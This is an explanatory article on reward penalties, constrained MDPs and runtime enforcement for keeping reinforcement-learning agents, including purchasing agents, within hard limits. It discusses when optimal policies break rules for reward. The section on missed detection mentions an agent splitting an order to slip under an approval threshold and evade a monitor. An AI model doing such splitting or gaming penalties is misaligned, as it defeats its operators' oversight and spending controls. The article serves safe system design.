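# Reward penalties and hard constraints in reinforcement learning

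## How rewards, penalties and constraints work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games and train language models to carry out tasks with software tools. Often the designer also wants the agent to stay within a limit. For example, a car must not hit a pedestrian, and a program that buys supplies must not exceed its budget.

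The two basic ways to keep an agent within a limit are to subtract a finite penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the limit and to make breaking the limit impossible. A penalty is easy to implement because it changes only the reward, so ordinary training algorithms work unchanged. Blocking violations requires extra machinery, but it works even when breaking the limit would earn the agent more reward. Whether a penalty is enough depends on the environment, the kind of limit and how well the training goes.

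### An agent that buys supplies

In *SARC*, a framework for governing AI agents while they run, Besanson (2026) simulated a purchasing agent that needed a manager's approval for any order above €50,000. The agent's reward was the total amount it spent, a deliberately poor measure that created pressure to break the rule. A version with a single order is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *state* describes the situation in which the agent acts. Here it is an unapproved request for €60,000 of equipment. The agent has two *actions*: order at once or ask for approval. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. If the agent asks, the request is approved a day later with probability 0.9 and refused with probability 0.1. The reward is the amount spent in thousands of euros, so it is 60 on the day the order goes out and 0 otherwise.

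A problem with these parts is called a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), explains that "Markov" refers to a condition on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. To stay within a limit such as a monthly budget, an agent therefore needs the amount already spent in its state. Otherwise it cannot tell whether it can afford the next order.

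A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95 and one step a day, a reward of 1 tomorrow counts as 0.95 today, and a reward of 1 every day forever, starting today, adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

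Ordering the equipment at once has a return of 60. Asking first has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.9 × 60 = 51.3. Any policy that mixes the two has an expected return between these values. For example, ordering at once 30% of the time and asking first otherwise has an expected return of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 51.3 = 53.9. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, therefore always orders at once, which breaks the company's rule.

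### Three places to put the limit

The designer can write the limit into the reward r by subtracting a penalty M whenever the agent places an unapproved order. With M = 20, ordering at once is worth 40 and asking is still worth 51.3, so the optimal policy is to ask. The two actions tie at M = 8.7, the *break-even penalty*. Any M above that is a *sufficient penalty*, meaning a finite penalty large enough that every optimal policy respects the limit. The equivalent term in optimisation theory is "exact penalty".

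If the request is for €600,000, ordering at once is worth 580 after the penalty of 20, and asking is worth 513. The optimal policy therefore orders at once and takes the penalty, and the break-even penalty has risen to 87. In general, the optimal policy breaks a rule whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. The textbook chapter gives the example of a robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever it drains its battery and has to be rescued. If searching on a low battery seldom drains it completely, the best policy is to keep searching and accept an occasional rescue.

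A second place is the optimisation problem itself. In a *constrained Markov decision process* the designer keeps costs apart from reward and sets a bound on each cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the bound. If an unapproved order has a cost of 1 and d = 0, only policies that always ask for approval meet the constraint. This holds for both the €60,000 order and the €600,000 one, because no amount of reward offsets the cost. Many algorithms solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that they adjust during training until the policy meets the constraint. But the formula only defines what counts as a solution, so a badly trained policy can still place the order without approval.

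*Runtime enforcement* does this with a filter outside the policy that checks each action and blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. For example, the company's payment system could reject any order above €50,000 that has no approval on file. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) describes the environment and the filter together as a new environment, in which the agent need only maximise reward. The filter's designer is then responsible for making sure the constraints are met.

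Such blocks already exist for purchasing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), financial technology companies are building payment cards for AI agents that can authorize anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. The article adds that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. A block enforces only the written rule, which may be narrower than the rule its writer intended. An agent may also exceed a limit before a monitor can detect it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for capping what AI agents consume, notes that a monitor can count the tokens (units of text) in a call to a language model only after the call has ended.

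### Four kinds of limit

Besanson distinguishes hard constraints, which no policy may violate, from soft constraints, which an agent may break for a declared penalty, and escalation constraints, under which a human makes the decision. A reward penalty is a natural fit for a soft constraint because the designer wants to discourage violations without forbidding them.

When a limit can't be traded against reward, its exact wording matters a good deal. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven commonly used formulations. Four of them show most of the differences that affect penalties. In the table, P is probability, η is the tolerated risk and B is the budget.

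| Limit | Condition | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never violate | P(violation at any step) = 0 | No order above €50,000 goes out without approval |
| Violate with probability at most η | P(violation at any step) ≤ η | The chance of overspending in a month is at most 5% |
| Keep an average cost below a bound | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Spending averages at most €100,000 a month |
| Keep total spending within a budget in every run | P(Σ cₜ ≤ B) = 1 | No month's spending exceeds €100,000 |

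One policy can satisfy some of these constraints and violate others. Suppose an agent spends €90,000 in 99 months out of 100 and €1 million in the remaining month. Its average is €99,100, so it meets the bound on average spending. It overspends in 1% of months, so it also meets the 5% limit. But it violates the constraint that every month stay within budget, because it exceeds the €100,000 budget by €900,000 in one month. Similarly, an agent that places twenty orders of €10,000 in one month follows the approval rule but spends twice the budget.

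A *hard constraint* is a condition that the agent must never violate, whatever reward a violation would bring. A budget that must hold in every run is also a hard constraint. If the state includes the money left, the budget becomes a limit on each order, which must never exceed that amount. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents by including the remaining tool calls and output tokens in the state.

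A bound d on the expected total cost is a hard constraint only when d is zero. Costs in these problems are never negative, so if their expected total is zero, the probability of a violation is also zero. When d is above zero, the constraint allows some violations.

Limits on the probability of violation are hard to handle directly, as Wachi and colleagues explain. One workaround is to limit the expected number of violations instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, so keeping it below a given limit keeps the probability below that limit too. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses the probability form for language-model agents. It requires the chance of exceeding each size of budget to stay below a set level, and also subtracts a penalty from the reward.

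### When it is already too late

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. No action can now prevent the collision, even though the car has not hit anyone yet. At 15 metres per second, it would need about 14 metres and could still stop in time.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a car like this to illustrate what they call an *irrecoverable state*, which leads to a violation whatever the agent does but is not a violation itself. From a *viable state*, by contrast, some policy can avoid violation forever. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define the *viability kernel* as the set of all viable states, and call a policy safe if it avoids failure with certainty from every state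 in the kernel.

Spending also has irrecoverable states, in which an agent has not yet overspent but inevitably will. For example, it may have €30,000 left and a €40,000 instalment due next week on a contract it cannot cancel.

No penalty, bound or block can rescue an agent from a nonviable state, one from which it can no longer avoid a violation, so a hard constraint makes sense only for an agent that starts in a viable state. A runtime check that looks for a collision only in the next instant lets a car accelerate until braking can no longer prevent one, so the check has to block actions that leave the viable states. A penalty on the collision arrives some steps after the decision that made the collision unavoidable, so discounting reduces its effect on that decision. Designers usually cannot list the nonviable states in advance. Thomas and colleagues observe that an engineer may well know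 which states count as violations, but must understand how the system moves to know which states lead to them.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If that is right, a limit can be encoded in the reward, and a separate constraint is at most a convenience.

Szepesvári asked in 2020 whether constrained problems fit this picture and concluded that in general they do not. Suppose the purchasing agent's company tolerates an unapproved order with probability up to 0.3 (d = 0.3). The best policy within that bound orders at once three times in ten, for a return of 53.9, but no penalty makes it the only optimal policy. With a penalty below 8.7, the optimal policy always orders at once. Above 8.7 it always asks, and at exactly 8.7 every policy ties, including the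 one that breaks the rule every time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out the general obstacle, which is that a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, whereas a constrained goal may have only randomised ones.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under its reading of the hypothesis, a reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over time. Constrained goals can violate two of the classical axioms, independence and continuity.

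Of the axioms of expected utility, a hard constraint violates continuity. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an approved order, B no order and C an unapproved order. Under a hard constraint, A for certain is better than B, but any gamble with some chance of C is worse than B, so there is no break-even point. A finite penalty always creates one.

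Penalties can enforce hard constraints in some cases. The theorem concerns rewards that reproduce a whole ranking of policies, but a designer usually needs only the top of the ranking to be right. With M = 20 and the €60,000 order, the top policy always asks. The penalised reward still ranks a policy that breaks the rule once in a hundred times above one that never buys anything. A hard constraint would not allow that ranking, but it makes no difference to an agent that follows the optimal policy. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that expressive power is only one question to ask about rewards, and that much of their history has more to do with what they make easy to compute.

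Published results on penalties can look contradictory because they differ on whether the designer sets the penalty before or after knowing the environment. Besanson shows that for any finite penalty there is an environment in which the optimal policy still takes the forbidden risk. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, for a given environment and under mild assumptions, a large enough penalty on failure makes the optimal behaviour safe.

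A designer who has to choose between a penalty and a block can therefore take the decisions in this order:

1. State the limit: which of the four kinds it is, and from which states an agent can keep it.
2. Check whether a sufficient penalty exists in this environment. For some limits none does.
3. Work out its size from the rewards at stake, the probability of a violation and the delay before the penalty arrives.
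4. Check that training finds a policy that respects the limit. A sufficient penalty is a fact about optimal policies, and training may stop short of one.
5. If any of these checks fails, enforce the limit at runtime.

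## Why no finite penalty enforces a hard constraint in every environment

No finite penalty is large enough to enforce a hard constraint in every environment, so a designer cannot set the penalty once and reuse it everywhere. However large the penalty, in some environments a risky action is so unlikely to violate the constraint that the agent earns more reward on average by taking it.

### A small risk that pays

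Besanson proves this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of G with probability 1 − ε and otherwise causes a violation, which incurs the penalty M and ends the run. The hard constraint is that no violation ever occurs.

Each use of the risky action has an expected reward of

(1 − ε)G − εM

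The safe action is worth 0, so the optimal policy takes the risk whenever this amount is positive. Rearranging gives the condition

ε < G / (G + M)

A violation also ends the run, so the agent loses its later rewards, but this does not change the threshold. A policy that always takes the risk has an expected return of [(1 − ε)G − εM] / [1 − γ(1 − ε)]. The denominator is positive, so the return has the same sign as the numerator, which is the expected reward from taking the risk once.

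Suppose the reward G is 1 and the penalty M is 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. If the risky action causes a violation once in 2,000 uses (ε = 0.0005), each use has an expected value of 0.9995 − 0.5 = 0.4995, and the optimal policy takes the risk every time. Over 1,000 visits, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. A penalty of 10,000 would stop the agent from taking this risk, but not from taking a risk of 1 in 20,000.

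A constrained Markov decision process avoids the problem because limiting expected violations to zero rules out the risky action for any G and ε.

In the purchasing example, a fixed penalty failed because a larger order brought a larger gain. Capping the reward would not solve the problem in every environment, because a fixed penalty also fails in Besanson's example, where G stays at 1 and only the probability changes.

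The example depends on what the designer penalises. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 each time the agent takes the risky action, whether or not a violation follows. The action then yields at most 1 − 2 = −1, so a single finite penalty works for every value of ε. But to set this penalty, the designer has to know in advance which actions are risky and how much reward they can bring, not just what a violation looks like.

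### Which comes first, the penalty or the environment?

Besanson chooses ε after M. That order matters, because it separates two claims that sound alike:

- For every finite penalty, there is an environment in which it fails.
- There is an environment in which every finite penalty fails.

The example proves only the claim that each penalty fails somewhere. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Once ε has a known value above zero, any M above G(1 − ε)/ε makes the risky action worth less than the safe one. With G = 1, the break-even penalties are:

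| Chance of a violation per use | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

The break-even penalty grows without limit as the risk shrinks, but it is finite for each risk in the table. Deterring an agent from taking the 1-in-2,000 risk therefore requires a penalty of just over 1,999 rather than 1,000.

Besanson words the general result, Proposition 1, more strongly, writing that "there exist deployment settings" in which "no finite additive penalty term" can guarantee that every optimal policy satisfies a hard constraint while preserving the original objective. Read literally, this means that every finite penalty fails in some single setting, which the example does not establish. The proposition follows if a "setting" is a whole class of environments, such as automated purchasing in general, and the designer cannot rule out values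 of ε close to zero.

The literal reading is false even with the condition about preserving the original objective. With ε = 0.0005, a penalty of 2,000 makes the safe action optimal. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so their returns and ranking stay the same.

Besanson accepts that some reward functions can represent a constraint, and claims only that finite penalties cannot do so in general while keeping the original objective. Besanson also describes the example as a recurring pattern rather than a general theorem. The argument is sound when read within these limits.

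In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty is always sufficient if the agent starts in a viable state. Outside this class, there are single environments in which no finite penalty is enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a model of an AI agent under oversight, rules out arbitrarily small risks by assuming that every unsafe policy causes a violation with probability at least η. A finite penalty then guarantees safety, and the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/η.

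An engineer who trains a robot for one well-measured warehouse can study the environment before choosing the penalty. A company that sells the same purchasing agent to thousands of customers sets the penalty before seeing their environments, and some customer may have a supplier, a contract or a software fault that makes a violation rare and profitable.

### Rewards chosen without knowing the probabilities

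Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they do not know the transition probabilities and can only sample transitions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer who does not know these probabilities can express a safety objective as a reward. It considers any discounted reward, not just a penalty added to an existing one.

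The safety objective is to maximise the probability of staying in safe states forever. A *translation* takes the states, the actions, the starting state and the objective, and produces a reward. Because it does not use the transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal under the reward must also be optimal for safety, whatever those probabilities are. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted rewards achieves this, even if the designer chooses the discount factor freely and lets the reward depend on the agent's whole history.

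They prove the result for the task of reaching a goal and note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety. In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between two actions. The direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step. Suppose that some discounted reward gave the right answer for all values of p and q. The contradiction takes four steps:

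1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action always reaches the goal and the slow one never does, so the direct action must have the higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t together add up to no more than half that margin.
3. Raise q slightly above 0, so little that an agent in the waiting state will almost certainly still be there at step t. The slow action's return hardly changes in the first t steps, and later steps matter too little to close the gap. But the slow action now reaches the goal eventually with probability 1.
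4. Lower p slightly below 1. The direct action still has the higher return, although it now sometimes fails and the slow action never does.

The wrong policy therefore maximizes the reward. As in the penalty example, we fix the reward first and then choose probabilities for which it fails.

The same thing can happen with safety. Each day, an agent can patch a faulty pipe, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a burst that day, or attempt a repair, which has a 90% chance of bursting the pipe at once and otherwise fixes it permanently. If the agent patches the pipe every day, it will eventually burst. An immediate repair has a 10% chance of keeping it from ever bursting, which makes it the safest policy.

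With a penalty M for a burst and a discount factor of 0.95, the repair has an expected discounted penalty of 0.9M. Patching forever has an expected discounted penalty of 0.001M / (1 − 0.95 × 0.999), or about 0.02M, because the burst usually comes so late that discounting removes most of its weight. The optimal policy therefore patches every day. Raising M does not change this policy, since it multiplies both expected penalties by the same factor.

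A discount factor of 0.9999 would make the agent attempt the repair. But if the daily risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the expected discounted penalty for patching forever would be only about 0.5M, and the agent would go back to patching. A designer who does not know the daily risk cannot tell how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Alur and colleagues find the same dependence in published methods for turning logical specifications into rewards. Those methods work once a parameter is large enough, but the required size depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

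Discounting causes the difficulty, and Alur and colleagues show that using a long-run average avoids it. The agent receives 1 every day up to a burst and 0 after it. The long-run average is then 1 if the pipe never bursts and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability that the pipe never bursts, whatever the transition probabilities.

In the pipe example, no policy is certain to stay safe, so the agent does not start in a viable state. Every safety counterexample of this kind must have that feature, because if some policy is certain to stay safe, the designer can set the reward to −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Safe policies have a return of 0 and all others have a negative return, so the optimal policies are exactly the safe ones for any transition probabilities. But this reward gives the agent no task. Once the designer adds a reward for completing one, taking a small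 risk can again increase the return, as in Besanson's example. The impossibility result therefore applies most directly to agents that cannot be certain of staying safe, while Besanson's argument applies to agents that could stay safe but get a higher return by taking a risk.

Measuring the probabilities before setting the reward also has limits. Alur and colleagues show that, for safety objectives, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, even with high probability, after a number of mistakes that depends only on the problem's size and the required accuracy. This is because a risky action will probably produce the same data as a safe one if the risk is small enough.

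An engineer who tests the action that violates the constraint 1 time in 2,000 has a 61% chance of seeing no violation in 1,000 tries. That result suggests that ε is small. But the break-even penalty rises as ε falls, so to set M the engineer needs to know that ε is not too small, which a test without violations cannot establish.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of reaching a goal, for which finite-sample guarantees are possible if the smallest nonzero transition probability is known. The paper's algorithm is not given this probability, so it uses estimates of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, collecting data and computing a policy at each stage. The estimate eventually falls below the true value, and with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. But that stage depends on properties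 of the environment that the user does not know, so the user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

### Hard constraints and the continuity axiom

In decision theory, the threshold G/(G + M) is also the break-even probability that the continuity axiom requires when the three outcomes are a reward of 1, a reward of 0 and a violation. With a penalty of 1,000, a gamble that has a 1/1,001 chance of a violation and otherwise gives a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0, the same as the safe action.

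Under a hard constraint, as with the unapproved order, there is no break-even point. Raising the penalty moves the penalised agent's break-even point towards zero but never all the way, so there are always some risks between zero and that point that the agent accepts and the hard constraint forbids.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the preference behind a hard constraint as an axiom called *Safety First*, under which any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble with none. Such preferences can still be represented mathematically, but this takes more than one number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy the other axioms of expected utility, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by lists of numbers in *lexicographic* order. Lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so a later number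 matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that when there is one kind of unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. In the simplest case they are

(−probability of a violation, expected reward)

The risky action in the example scores (−0.0005, 0.9995) and the safe action scores (0, 0). The safe action has the higher first number, so it ranks above the risky action however large the risky action's reward is.

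This ranking also gives a choice when no policy is certain to be safe. No policy can then satisfy a constraint that sets the expected number of violations to zero, but a lexicographic agent still picks the policy with the lowest probability of a violation. In the pipe example, it would attempt the repair.

Constraints that tolerate some cost differ in that they can also violate the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two options not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the average of a second score at zero or above. Option A has a reward of 0.5 and a score of 0. Option B has a reward of 1 and a score of −1, so only A is acceptable. Now mix each option half and half with option C, which has a reward of 0 and a score of 1. Both mixtures are acceptable,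 but the agent now prefers the one with B, because its reward is 0.5 and the reward of the one with A is only 0.25.

Lexicographic preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, as a result, a finite lexicographic problem with discounting always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A constrained problem may have no such policy.

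A penalty can still work in an environment that is known and fixed, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler single reward may be enough there. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward based on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as a lexicographic objective. However, for any one policy that does not randomise or depend on the past, some reward makes that policy optimal.

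Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking of policies usually matters, because in complex environments an algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. In the running example, a penalty of 2,000 is large enough in theory, but it puts the risky action only 0.0005 below the safe one. A training algorithm that misses such a small difference may settle on the risky action.

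### The objection from tiny risks

An agent with lexicographic preferences gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. If every car journey has some chance of killing a pedestrian, a self-driving car that ranks avoiding such deaths above everything else will stay parked, even if the chance is one in a trillion and the passenger needs to get to a hospital.

Absolute moral prohibitions raise the same problem, as Jackson and Smith discussed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends it to any theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to avoid every risk of breaking a promise would rule out almost everything. A prohibition only on acts that are certain to break a promise would hardly ever apply,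 because almost nothing is certain.

One reply is to tolerate risks below a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolute moral theories can guide action under risk if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But small risks add up, as Huemer shows with two acts that each carry a risk just below the threshold. Each is permissible whether or not the person also performs the other, but performing both exceeds the threshold and is forbidden. In his example of a criminal court, a court that demands certainty can never convict anyone, while one that accepts less will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials.

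A fixed threshold on the risk of each action removes the dependence on reward but still lets the risks accumulate. With a threshold of 0.1% per action, the agent can take a 0.05% risk on every visit, which again gives a 39% chance of a violation over 1,000 visits. A finite penalty already acts as a threshold on each action, but that threshold rises with the reward. With M = 1,000, the agent accepts any risk below about 0.1% when G = 1 and any risk below about 1% when G = 10.

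Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that moral constraints protect individual people, so a risk to one person need not be added to a risk to another. This argument could apply to a car that passes a thousand different pedestrians and exposes each to a tiny risk. It is less convincing when the same person or company bears the risk every time, as the owner of a purchasing agent does.

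A designer can instead set the threshold for the whole run. If the agent may cause a violation with probability at most 1%, it can take the 1-in-2,000 risk 20 times. The 21st time would exceed the limit, although it is no more dangerous than the first. This is awkward for a moral theory, because an act becomes wrong due to earlier, unrelated acts. But engineers would treat the limit as an ordinary risk budget, which the agent can follow by tracking how much risk it has already taken. The limit is no longer a hard constraint, however, because it only bounds the probability of violation.

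Another reply keeps the prohibition absolute but applies it to kinds of action instead of outcomes. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that moral prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts, and that a theory of them should not multiply the badness of a wrong by its probability. He imagines a truck driver who could save time by crossing farmland where children too short for the driver to see often run about. The driver must not cross, even to deliver food to people in a famine. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land, and the driver with the food should then cross, even though there is still a small chance that a child is there. In Tenenbaum's view, the lower risk makes crossing a different kind of act.

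Rules about actions suit software well. An agent can never be completely sure of following a rule about an outcome, such as "Never cause an unauthorised payment". But it can follow the rule "Never send an order above €50,000 without an approval on file" every time, and still earn reward, by checking for the approval before it acts. A rule about an action also makes the penalty easier to set, because taking the forbidden action is certain to violate the rule. If the penalty arrives at once, it only has to exceed the largest gain from breaking the rule and doesn't have to be increased to offset a small probability of violation.

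Rules about actions do not remove all uncertainty. Huemer considers a related proposal, that the absolute prohibition covers only intended harm, and objects that people cannot be fully certain even of their own intentions. Likewise, an approval on file may be forged. A larger problem is that obeying a rule may not prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. A car can keep to the speed limit, stop at every red light and still hit a pedestrian. Stricter rules would make this less likely but would also make the car slower, so their writers must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

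## Checking whether a sufficient penalty exists

If there are finitely many states and actions and the start state is viable, some finite penalty is always sufficient, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Cases where no finite penalty is sufficient arise mostly when the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as a range of speeds, and can make its risk arbitrarily small.

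### The proof for finite problems

Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π before any penalty, and let C(π) be its expected discounted number of violations. If the designer subtracts M for each violation, the policy's penalised return is

R(π) − M·C(π)

A policy is safe if C(π) = 0. A deterministic policy picks one fixed action in each state, so n states and k actions allow at most kⁿ deterministic policies. This number can be enormous. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a test grid of 30 cells in which an agent can stay put or move in four directions. That allows up to 5³⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10²¹. The proof only needs the number to be finite:

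1. Every unsafe deterministic policy has C(π) above zero. Since there are finitely many of them, one has the smallest value. Call this value η, the *violation margin*.
2. Let Rₘₐₓ be the highest return of any policy. With the penalty, an unsafe deterministic policy gets at most Rₘₐₓ − Mη.
3. Let Rₛ be the highest return of any safe policy. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so the best of them still gets Rₛ.
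4. Every unsafe deterministic policy is therefore worse than the best safe one if

M > (Rₘₐₓ − Rₛ) / η

The right-hand side is finite because η is above zero, so a sufficient penalty exists.

Suppose the purchasing agent with the €60,000 request has a third option. It can immediately order €58,000 of the equipment under an earlier approval, but there is a 10% chance that the approval has expired.

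| Policy | Return | Expected violations | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 51.3 | 0 | – |
| Order €60,000 at once | 60 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Order €58,000 on the old approval | 58 | 0.1 | 67 |

A penalty of 20 was enough when the agent had only two options. Now the old approval is worth 58 − 2 = 56 after the penalty, which is more than asking is worth. The margin is 0.1, so by the formula any penalty above (60 − 51.3)/0.1 = 87 works, though any penalty above 67 is enough. The formula gives a higher threshold than necessary because it combines the highest return with the smallest number of violations, which belong to different policies.

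A designer can tell that the margin is positive without listing the policies. If an unsafe policy can reach a violation, it can do so along a path that visits no state twice, which takes at most n steps. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, then C(π) is at least (γp)ⁿ. For 30 states, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. The bound is enough to prove that a sufficient penalty exists, but it is far too small to help choose one.

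### Randomised policies

There are infinitely many randomised policies, and their risk can be far below η. For example, the purchasing agent could order €60,000 at once with probability one in a million and otherwise ask. Its expected number of violations would be 0.000001. But its gain over always asking shrinks in the same proportion, to 0.0000087, so the break-even penalty is still 8.7.

The same holds for every randomised policy in a finite problem. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often, on average and after discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of each entry times its reward, and the expected violations are the same sum with costs in place of rewards. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes how this turns a finite constrained problem into a linear program, in which both the objective and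 the constraints are linear.

The occupancy measure of any randomised policy is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so the agent could get the same expected return and violations by drawing a deterministic policy at random at the start and following it throughout. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs such mixtures for problems that are certain to end. Discounted problems can be treated as problems of this kind by giving each step a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. A mixture needs at most d + 1 deterministic policies to match d quantities, so three are enough to match both return and violations. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run averages.

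The penalised return of a randomised policy is therefore also a weighted average. If the policy can violate the constraint, its mixture includes at least one unsafe deterministic policy, which gets less than Rₛ when the penalty is above the bound. No other policy in the mixture gets more than Rₛ, so the average is below Rₛ and the randomised policy is not optimal.

### What to check

The proof relies on four conditions:

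1. Some policy is safe from the start state.
2. Rewards are bounded.
3. The violation margin is positive.
4. The penalty applies to every violation and to nothing else.

To check whether a safe policy exists, a designer only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The designer first deletes every action that might cause a violation, then deletes every state with no actions left and every action that might lead to a deleted state, repeating this second step until nothing changes. The remaining states are the viable ones, and the start state must be among them for a safe policy to exist.

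In a problem too large for this procedure, the designer can train with two very large penalties and compare the returns. *Safe Value Functions* shows that the best penalised return from a viable state stops changing once the penalty is sufficient, while from a nonviable state it falls without limit as the penalty grows. If training finds the optimal policies, a lower return under the larger penalty suggests that no policy is safe from that state or that the smaller penalty is insufficient.

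Rewards are always bounded in a finite problem, but they may not be when the agent controls an uncapped amount. The break-even penalty for an unapproved order is 14.5% of the order's value, so no finite penalty is enough if the purchasing agent can place orders of any size. A penalty that grows with the violation does not always help. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (Jiao, Phạm and Tuyen, 2025) gives an example in which the penalty is proportional to the violation but the gain grows with its cube, so the gain exceeds the penalty whenever the violation is large enough. A designer can usually spot the problem by looking for uncapped amounts in the reward formula. In training, violations would cluster in the cases with the largest rewards. Without discounting, even small rewards can also add up to an infinite return in a run that never ends.

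A penalty can miss violations if deviations below the limit offset those above it. Suppose an agent may spend up to €5,000 a day and is penalized for its total deviation from that limit. If it spends €7,000 on Monday and €3,000 on Tuesday, the deviations cancel and the penalty is zero. Li and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated control system, where the best controller under a limit on the sum breaks the limit at an individual step. They instead count only the positive part of each deviation, so that Monday adds 2,000 to the penalty and Tuesday adds nothing. Taking the positive part also matters when the deviations are squared, because squaring Tuesday's deviation would penalize the agent for spending less than the limit.

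Violations can also escape detection. If a monitor catches a violation with probability q, the expected penalty is qM, so M has to be 1/q times as large as it would be with perfect detection. No penalty deters a violation that the monitor never catches. For example, an agent might split a €60,000 order into two orders of €30,000, each below the approval threshold. To find such violations, the designer needs a check that is independent of the monitor, such as an audit of a sample of orders.

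### When the margin vanishes

An agent chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, earns a reward of v and crashes with probability v². The only safe choice is v = 0. With a penalty M for a crash, the expected reward is

v − Mv²

For any M of at least 1/2, this is highest at v = 1/(2M), which is above zero however large M is.

| Penalty M | Optimal speed | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 in 400 |
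| 100 | 0.005 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 in 4,000,000 |

Every finite penalty fails in this one environment, whereas Besanson's example showed only that each finite penalty fails in some environment. The break-even penalty at speed v is v/v² = 1/v, which is finite for each speed but grows without limit as the agent slows down.

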